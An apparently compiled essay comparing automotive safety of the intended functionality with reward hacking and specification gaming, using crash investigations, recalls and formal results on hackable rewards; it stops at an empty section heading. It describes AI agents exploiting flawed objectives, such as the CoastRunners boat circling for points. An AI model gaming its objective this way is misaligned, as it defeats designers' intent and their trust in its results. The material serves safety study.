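# Insufficient Function and Excess Optimization as Sources of Hazard in Learned Systems

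## Two ways a system with no broken part can cause harm

A learned system is a machine or program that gets its behaviour from training, on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The software that finds lane lines in a car's camera images is usually learned, as are many programs that control robots or play games. A learned system can cause harm even when every sensor works and all the code works as intended. Sometimes the system is too weak for its situation and does not see, predict or steer well enough. At other times it is strong, but its training has aimed it at a goal that the designers specified badly.

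Two groups have studied these hazards, mostly separately. Automotive safety engineers study insufficient function under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which has had its own international standard since 2022. Artificial intelligence researchers study badly written goals under the names *reward hacking* and *specification gaming*. Comparing the two is a synthesis rather than accepted doctrine in either field. The fields use different vocabularies, and some words they share, especially "specification", have slightly different meanings in each.

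### Faults, hazards and what functional safety leaves out

Safety engineers use the word "fault" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of an engineering tool, defines it in the usual way, as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or a whole system to fail. Cracked solder joints and software bugs are both faults. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which for a car means dangerous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole, such as not braking for a stopped truck. One hazard can have very different causes. The car may not brake because a cable has come loose, or because an undamaged camera did not distinguish the truck from its background.

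ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers faults like the loose cable. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the terms in that definition. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or unintended behaviour, of a system *with respect to its design intent*.

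That last qualification means that a system is judged against its design intent, while the intent itself is not questioned. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. One incident on their list shows how this assumption can fail, although they do not use it for exactly this purpose. A manufacturer had programmed a driving automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, against traffic law, which led to a safety recall in the United States. A car that rolled through a stop sign was working as its manufacturer intended. ISO 26262 has a related limit. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety vocabulary* states that the standard does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it has failed.

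This approach is adequate for much of a car's electronics. Airbags and stability control have long-established design and test methods, and engineers know fairly well what such systems must do. It is less adequate when a system has to work out what is happening around the car from limited, incomplete and noisy measurements. Some radar pulses produce no return, sensors have finite range, and one object can hide another. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls functional safety "inward looking" for this reason, and gives "ghost" objects in radar measurements and cameras blinded by direct sunlight as examples of problems that arise from the system's surroundings. The system's decisions can also be at fault. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a vehicle that satisfies ISO 26262 perfectly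 can still cause accidents if its behavioural logic is wrong.

SOTIF arose to fill this gap. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first issued a preliminary document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), aimed at emergency braking and at driver assistance of levels 1 and 2 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5. At those levels, a human driver still watches the road. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022 and grew from 54 pages to 181. It applies to levels 1 to 5, including self-driving cars, and adds a clause on monitoring vehicles once customers are using them. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) already lists the standard as due for revision.

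According to its introduction, ISO 21448 is needed because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" (ISO, 2022). ISO 21448 drops that assumption, and its definition of a hazard accordingly replaces "malfunctioning" in the ISO 26262 wording with "hazardous". SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from *functional insufficiencies*, which are of two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a detector that misses some pedestrians. An insufficiency of specification is a requirement that is missing, incomplete or wrong for some situation, such as a braking level that the designers set too low for a given scenario (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023, *STEAM & MoSAFE*). Either kind becomes dangerous only when circumstances on the road, which the standard calls triggering conditions, activate it.

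ISO divides the work between standards roughly as follows:

| Cause of a hazardous event | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|
| Faults in the electrical or electronic system | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers or other road users | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| An attack through a security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |
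| Direct harm from a technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |

The distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, meaning one built in at the design stage, but separates the two because their countermeasures differ. Czarnecki and Kuwajima likewise hold that both standards cover insufficiencies of components, but that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough. To make the comparison with reward hacking clearer, "fault" here means only a departure from the specification. A system that meets its specification but is still dangerous therefore has no fault, however bad the specification may be.

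### Rewards, proxies and the search for a higher score

The other hazard needs some background in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position of a robot's joints. It chooses an action, and it receives a number called the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the *policy*. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and people commonly call the program that acts on it an *agent*. Training consists of changing the parameters a little at a time so that the policy earns more. If a policy collects rewards r₁, r₂, and so on up to r_T over an attempt of T steps, training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

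r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

The designers' goals affect this sum only through the rewards they chose. If those rewards leave out something the designers wanted, training cannot take it into account.

A real car or robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous to train by trial and error, so much of the training takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the world would respond to each action. The simulator is an approximation too, and a policy can earn reward from the simulator's errors. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

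Designers rarely know how to write down everything they want. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that should carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. They call this full wish the ideal specification. The designers might program a formula that encourages the robot to keep some distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position. Rudner and Toner call this formula the design specification, and the robot's observed behaviour in use the revealed specification. In reinforcement learning, the full wish is called the *intended objective*, and the formula is called the *proxy objective*, the reward or score that training maximizes.

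A proxy can work well over the range of behaviour its designers had in mind and fail outside it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot whose success usually rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If the designers reward the use of bleach, the robot can earn reward by pouring it down the drain. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. How far training moves from ordinary behaviour depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how widely and how long training searches for behaviour that scores higher. Under light pressure the robot may just clean, since cleaning uses bleach, but a wider search is more likely to find the strategy of pouring bleach down the drain.

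The term "reward hacking", in its present use, goes back to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Amodei and colleagues, which listed it as one of five research problems. The paper used the term for cases in which an easy solution formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. For "specification gaming", Rudner and Toner cite a list of examples that Victoria Krakovna published under that name on her blog in April 2018. The list had grown to around 60 entries by 2020, when an article by Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The two terms overlap enough to be used as synonyms, although later authors have tried to give reward hacking a stricter, formal definition.

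Amodei and colleagues made a similar distinction three years before ISO's first document on SOTIF, sorting accidents by where the design process had gone wrong. In one group, the objective is wrong, and maximizing it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In another, the objective is right but the system learns from poor training data or uses a model too simple for its task, so better learning would remove the harm. (In a third group, the designers can judge behaviour correctly, but doing so often is impractical.) These groups match SOTIF's categories only approximately. A model too simple for its task is clearly a performance insufficiency, but the standard's other category, the insufficient specification, may also cover a wrong objective, though this is harder to settle than the wording suggests.

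### A camera in low sun and a boat in a lagoon

The first example is a lane-keeping system. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, software finds the painted lines in the image, and the system steers gently to keep the car between them. The owner's information in Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* warns that the system may not detect the lines when the car is driving into low sunlight, such as at dawn or dusk, and so may not keep the car in the middle of the lane. It also lists rain, snow and weak contrast between the lines and the road surface. No part has failed in any of these cases. The camera works as designed, but the lines do not stand out clearly enough in the image for the software to find them.

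There is also evidence of the problem beyond the warning in the owner's manual. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, tested an open-source camera-based driver assistance system by day, at night, in rain and in glare, and recorded significant failures. In a more serious case that is still open, the US road safety regulator NHTSA stepped up an investigation in March 2026 of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The regulator is concerned that the system does not notice when glare or airborne dust has degraded its cameras, or that it warns the driver too late. In each of the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, the system had lost track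 of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, but its July follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common conditions, so it is hard to attribute the crashes to unusual circumstances.

The second example is an experiment with CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and used it as the reward. Training produced a policy that steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there,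 knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

Simple arithmetic shows how circling the lagoon can outscore finishing the course. Suppose a run through the course collects 1,000 points and then ends, while each circuit of the lagoon collects 50. With these invented numbers, the circling boat is ahead from the twenty-first circuit onwards, and every further circuit widens its lead. Clark and Amodei report that circling did score higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way. The policy had therefore found the better strategy by the measure it was trained on, rather than getting stuck halfway to learning how to race.

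Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In the original account, the points were the game's own score. This small discrepancy affects how one pictures the mistake, because the researchers at OpenAI had adopted an existing score that looked like a fair measure of playing well, rather than writing a foolish formula themselves. The example has remained the standard one, and Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opened a talk with it more than eight years later.

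In low sun, the lane-keeping system cannot do what its designers wanted, while the boat does very well at the task its designers specified. A camera with better contrast in glare would help the car, but a better training algorithm with the same score as its reward would most likely make the boat circle more efficiently. The boat also harmed nobody, as OpenAI admits, and a computer game proves little on its own about cars or robots. These examples leave open how a missed line or a loosely chosen score leads to dangerous behaviour, and whether each problem shrinks or grows as systems become more capable. An investigator who sees only the crash also needs a way to tell which problem caused it, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other or even make it worse.

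## How a shortfall in function becomes a hazard

A car's software can have a serious weakness for years without hurting anyone, because the weakness causes harm only when several other things also go wrong. ISO 21448 describes the weakness and these other events as a chain of causes and effects. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give the example of a car that uses radar to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The radar's field of view is too narrow for bends, which makes no difference on a straight road. On a bend, with a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, the radar detects that vehicle late, so the car brakes late and hits it from behind.

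### The chain from weakness to harm

The chain starts with a functional insufficiency in an *element*, which is any hardware part or piece of software in the driving system. Here the element is the radar and the insufficiency is its narrow view. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition arises, in this case a slower vehicle on a bend. Triggering conditions are often combinations of factors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that when a detector misses an object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and whatever else made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. People inside the car can also create a triggering condition. A 2021 ISO draft of the standard gives the example of a user who opens a door and blocks a sensor's view.

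The insufficiency and the trigger together produce an erroneous output, such as a report that the lane ahead is empty. Such an error need not be dangerous. If a detector misses a stopped car in a single camera image, the brakes come on a fraction of a second late, and slightly harder braking compensates. But if the detector keeps missing the car, eventually no braking is hard enough. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore describe hazardous errors as patterns over time, for example the total time for which an obstacle goes undetected while the car approaches it. They consider the lack of such a concept a gap in the standard. Errors can also spread through the system, since a wrong detection may cause a wrong prediction of where an object will go, which may then cause a wrong plan.

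Once the errors affect the brakes or the steering, the vehicle as a whole behaves hazardously. This behaviour can still be harmless if, for example, the car fails to brake on an empty road. The surroundings therefore play a part both in triggering the error and in making the resulting behaviour dangerous, and different features of a scene may be responsible for each. For example, an obstacle's colour may affect whether a camera-based system detects it but not how dangerous it is to fail to brake, while a slippery road makes late braking more dangerous without changing the camera's image.

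Someone may still prevent harm. The car's driver may brake, or the driver in front may speed up or change lanes. Safety engineers call this ability to avoid harm *controllability*. ISO 21448 uses the ISO 26262 definition, which refers to timely reactions by the people involved. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) want to add the driving system itself to that definition, because a self-driving car may have no driver to react. If neither a person nor the system reacts successfully, the chain ends in harm, which in both standards means injury to people, not damage to property.

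Putze and colleagues also found that the chain is less well defined than it looks. ISO 21448 does not define "hazardous behaviour", yet uses the phrase to define both the hazard that follows from it and the triggering condition that leads to it. They suggest defining harm first and working backwards, which removes the circularity without changing the order of events.

The late braking in the radar example could come from either kind of functional insufficiency. Suppose engineers require a detector to recognize vehicles 80 metres away, and it does, but the car needs 120 metres to stop from its top speed. This is an insufficiency of specification. If the engineers had required 120 metres and the detector missed one vehicle in fifty at that distance, it would be a performance insufficiency. Conrad and Schildbach give another example of a specification insufficiency, in which a motorway autopilot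 may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included the sign in its specification. It is less clear whether a flawed training reward is a gap of the same kind. In their examples of performance insufficiency, the computer may be too slow, or the steering too weak, for a manoeuvre that the specification describes correctly.

Performance insufficiencies are easier to look for than insufficiencies of specification, because testers can compare a detector's output with the objects that were really there, but have nothing to compare against when a requirement is missing. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticizes ISO 21448 for giving general guidelines on finding performance insufficiencies but referring to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. This criticism may be a little harsh, since Conrad and Schildbach worked from a list of methods in the standard that includes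 analysing the requirements. However, rereading existing requirements is a poor way to find missing ones.

### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 groups driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous for the system in question, and by whether its developers know about them. The groups have numbers:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

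Developers begin by describing what the function should do and its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as dry motorways. They then look for scenarios in which the function could cause harm. Each one they find moves from Area 3 to Area 2. It is still hazardous, but the developers can now make it safe by changing the system or restricting its use, which moves it to Area 1. They use road tests and simulations to find more Area 3 scenarios, and they keep looking after customers have the cars. No manufacturer could empty the two hazardous areas completely, so the aim is to shrink them until the remaining risk is reasonable.

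Area 3 is the difficult one because nobody can count unforeseen scenarios. One incident collected by Koopman and Widen involved a robotaxi following an articulated bus. The software detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front half and ignored the back half, and the car drove into the back half. Articulated buses are not rare, and a developer could easily have tested with one, but the developers had apparently not foreseen that the software might treat one bus as two objects and discard the nearer. Koopman and Widen note that the standard allows for gaps in the requirements, to be found through repeated experiments, but also relies on the assumption that developers can make a specification complete enough before they put the vehicles on the road. Incidents like this one suggest that the assumption is optimistic, at least for cities.

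### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. In its accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure on the trip.

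The pedestrian was not hard to detect. The radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, with the car travelling at 44 miles per hour. The car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a simple calculation shows that it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within the limits that Uber had set for its braking. The system did not use that distance because it never correctly predicted where she was going. The NTSB lists the changes in how the system classified her and predicted her path:

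| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
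| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along the lane. Because the system discarded an object's earlier positions each time its classification changed, it repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement across the road. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the prediction improved little, because the system then predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the road rather than across it.

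The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its explanation is not entirely clear, because it also says the software could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In either case, Uber had made the prediction depend on a label that this pedestrian did not receive.

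With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system placed her fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer round her as it had planned. Uber had been concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, called *action suppression*. During that second the system would check the hazard and work out another path, or the operator would take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. Uber had also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If the car could not avoid a collision within these limits, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as the limits allowed to make the impact less severe.

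The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength (7 divided by 5), which was longer than the time left when the delay began. Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision, though earlier braking might have made it less severe.

The operator also failed to prevent the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. Volvo's own emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran afterwards, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her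 movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the rest. However, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an obvious interest in the result.

The NTSB does not use SOTIF's two categories, so sorting these causes into them is an interpretation. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, because the sensors detected the woman but the software kept changing how it classified her. The missing provision for crossings away from a crosswalk was an insufficiency of specification. The rule that discarded an object's earlier positions, the delay before braking, and the decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable were most plausibly insufficiencies of specification too, since each worked as Uber had designed it. Either a better classifier or better rules around the same classifier might have prevented the crash. Uber's later changes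 included keeping an object's history when its label changes and applying the maximum permitted braking even when this can only reduce the severity of a collision.

The scenario was unknown only in the sense that Uber's design did not take it into account. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and signs telling pedestrians not to cross, so someone had evidently expected people to cross there.

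### School buses in Austin

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has had mixed success in breaking the chain, even though its service is more mature than Uber's experimental system and has a large fleet and frequent software updates. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, since children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus drove on while its signals were still active. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated the software on all of them by 17 November, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported.

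In SOTIF's terms, this was hazardous behaviour that had not led to harm. Waymo told reporters that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars behave more safely around school buses than human drivers do. The company also praised the Austin school district for reportedly reducing violations by human drivers, which had once exceeded 10,000 a year. That total is weak evidence about who is safer without the number of buses each group met. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, which carried the company's reply, reported at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars in Austin, at least four of them after the software update.

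An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how the recovery step can fail even when a person responds promptly. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Unlike the operator in Tempe, who had not been watching the road, this assistant did respond, but the answer turned a correct stop into a violation.

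In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. The new query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that most of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy. NHTSA has yet to identify the causes of these later incidents, so it would be premature to attribute them to poor perception, a bad rule or mistakes by remote staff. The record does suggest that knowing about a hazardous scenario is not enough to make it safe, since stopped school buses had been in Area 2 since at least the autumn of 2025.

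Another Waymo recall describes a single defect that may involve both kinds of insufficiency. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributes this to the car giving too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognize the zone is a limit of performance. The wrong priority is more naturally classed as an insufficiency of specification, although the system could also have learned it badly.

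### How often a trigger leads to harm

Because harm requires every step of the chain, engineers can estimate how often it will occur by multiplying the steps together. The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose a car meets a certain triggering condition once per 10,000 kilometres, its detector makes a hazardous error in 1 of 100 such encounters, and nobody recovers in 1 of 10 of those errors. The expected rate of harm is

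1/10,000 km × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 km,

or one harmful event per 10 million kilometres. If engineers make the detector ten times better, so that it errs in only 1 of 1,000 encounters, harm occurs once per 100 million kilometres.

An annex to ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation, which Putze and colleagues reproduce:

A_H = R_HB × P_E|HB × P_C|E × P_S|C.

Here A_H is the highest acceptable rate of a given harm and R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are the chances that the surroundings make the behaviour dangerous, that nobody brings the situation under control, and that the result is as severe as the harm in question. A manufacturer that knows these probabilities can solve for R_HB to find how often the car may behave hazardously.

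The annex also has a formula for how much evidence such a claim needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that events happen no more than once per given distance on average, a fleet must drive about three times that distance without one, assuming events occur at random at a constant rate. For one harmful event per 10 million kilometres this is 30 million kilometres, and for the better detector it is 300 million. By the same rule, the test driving before the Tempe crash could establish little. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or about 900,000 kilometres. Even if the same software had driven the whole distance, this could only have shown that such a crash happens less than about once per 300,000 kilometres.

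Putze and colleagues object that the standard's calculation covers only one route to harm, when there are usually several. In their example, a truck has sheets of ice on its load. A self-driving car may follow too closely because its sensors cannot properly observe the load, or it may respond to falling ice with an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified badly. Both can end with the ice hitting the car, so an analyst has to add the risks from both routes.

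The factors may also affect one another. The NTSB described the Tempe operator's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. If the tenfold better detector makes drivers so inattentive that recovery fails in 5 in 10 errors instead of 1 in 10, harm occurs once per 20 million kilometres and most of the benefit is lost.

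A more basic assumption is that the first factor, "once per 10,000 kilometres", depends only on the car's surroundings. Roads, weather and other people supply the triggering conditions, and the car meets them as often as they occur. One definition of a triggering condition, quoted in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), even requires it to be "external" to the vehicle. Putze and colleagues show that the assumption is not strictly true, because a car's own decisions affect which conditions it meets. A car that prefers motorways will follow more trucks, and so encounter more falling ice.

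The car gains nothing from the ice and meets more of it only as a side effect of choosing motorways. An analyst can measure the new rate of encounters and put it into the formula. The calculation would fail more seriously if training had rewarded the system for reaching situations in which its design was wrong, as it rewarded the boat in CoastRunners for returning to the lagoon. There would then be no fixed rate to multiply by, and a more skilful system might reach those situations more often. This did not happen in Tempe, where the car's software gained nothing from meeting a pedestrian in the road.

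## How optimization turns a gap in the objective into normal behaviour

A policy that learns by trial and error tries a very large number of behaviours, and training reinforces those that score well. If some behaviour scores well without doing what the designers wanted, the policy can find it during training and then learn to repeat it. Such a policy therefore doesn't encounter gaps in its objective only by chance, as Uber's car encountered the pedestrian in Tempe.

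### From one in a million to every time

Suppose that one candidate behaviour in a million exploits a gap in the objective. A single random try has a chance q = 1/1,000,000 of being the exploit, and N independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Number of tries | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.1 percent |
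| 1,000,000 | about 63 percent |
| 10,000,000 | about 99.995 percent |

A team that inspected a thousand behaviours would probably find nothing wrong, but a training run of ten million tries would almost certainly include the exploit.

One discovery in ten million tries would do little harm by itself, but training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose, again for illustration, that each round of training doubles the odds of the exploit against ordinary behaviour, starting from one to a million. After ten rounds, the policy uses the exploit about once in a thousand attempts, which a tester could easily mistake for a glitch. After twenty rounds it uses the exploit about half the time, and after thirty it behaves normally only about once in a thousand attempts.

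A weak detector keeps making errors at the same rate until engineers improve it. An exploit may start out far rarer than such errors, but training itself raises its probability towards one.

Both calculations simplify real training. Tries are not independent, because most are small variations on behaviour that has already scored well. An exploit is therefore much easier to find than it would be with independent tries if partial versions of it already earn some reward, as each extra target did for the boat in CoastRunners. An exploit may be out of reach if the only way to it leads through behaviour that scores worse. The number q is also hard to estimate, because nobody can list all the candidate behaviours, and it changes as the policy changes. Training will drop an exploit unless it outscores the best ordinary behaviour found so far. The calculations also leave out the designers, who might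 notice the odd behaviour and correct the reward.

The timing is also hard to predict. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not the best available even by the reward they were trained on, so a better search can change behaviour abruptly. In some of the experiments they cite, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A reward can therefore seem sound for much of a training run.

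### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to train on a proxy at all. Their definition compares two rewards without assuming anything about how training proceeds. Write J₁(π) for the average total that a policy π earns under one reward, and J₂(π) for its average total under another. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

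J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let J₁ be the proxy and J₂ the intended objective, and suppose that switching from policy π to policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂. In the boat race, π would be finishing the course and π′ circling the lagoon. The two rewards are *unhackable* on a set of policies if the set contains no such pair.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The rewards are therefore hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, because the proxy never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

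A proxy that gives 1 point for every room can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how much the owner values each room. If the owner values the kitchen at 2 points and the other two rooms at 1 and 1.5, no harmful reversal is possible. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), although the owner values the first option at 2.5 points and the second at 3. A designer who did not know whether the kitchen was worth 2 or 3 points could not tell whether the proxy was safe.

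The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of it. The set of all policies that choose their actions with some probability qualifies, because the probabilities can shift slightly in any direction. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set in the same order. Apart from a constant reward, which is useless for training, the only unhackable proxy is therefore one that already ranks the policies as the intended objective does.

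The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum. A reward assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, and the value adds up these numbers, weighted by how often the policy brings each combination about (its *visit counts*). In the space of possible visit counts, the value under each reward increases steadily in one direction, like the height of a tilted plane. Suppose the proxy increases to the north and the intended objective to the north-east. A step to the west-north-west then gains on the proxy and loses on the intended objective. Such a step exists unless both increase in exactly the same direction, and in an open set a small enough step always stays inside the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar picture of slopes to prove a more general theorem, which also covers errors in a simulator.

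In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that left out the kitchen was unhackable as long as the robot either cleaned a room or did not. Letting the robot act at random, which extends the published example, is enough to make the proxy hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and nothing else, so it averages 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy above the second, the reverse of the owner's preference.

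Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only good policies, which are the ones training should keep. It holds for the set of policies whose score is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds for the set of policies that are almost but not completely predictable.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. A robot that always does the same thing in the same situation has finitely many possible policies if there are finitely many situations and actions. A second theorem states that for any such set and any intended objective, there is another reward that is not constant, ranks the policies differently, and is still unhackable. The proof gradually changes the intended objective towards a reward that reverses one of its rankings, and stops when two policies tie.

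*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this second theorem in 2026. The original version required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. But with exactly two policies, a reward can only rank one higher, rank the other higher, or tie them. Two rewards that are not constant must then either agree completely or contradict each other, so the theorem's third possibility does not exist. The same holds for any number of policies whose visit counts all lie on one straight line. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the visit counts are not *collinear*. The 2026 paper regards the oversight as minor and does not change the theorem about open sets.

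The guarantee for finite sets is only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one the designers chose. The proof also constructs the safe proxy from the intended objective, which designers do not know how to write down. And there may be little room for simplification. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two situations and two actions, and so four deterministic policies. A proxy that only removes distinctions made by the true reward could rank two of these policies as equal, but every attempt to make three equal gave a constant reward.

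The theorem about open sets proves that a misleading pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse. The difference between them may also be tiny, because the definition counts every reversal regardless of size. It even counts harmless reversals, in which some very elaborate behaviour scores badly on the proxy but would do very well on the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a general assurance that a simplified reward is safe to maximize, but the size of the danger has to be measured case by case.

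### Rewards in early research on self-driving

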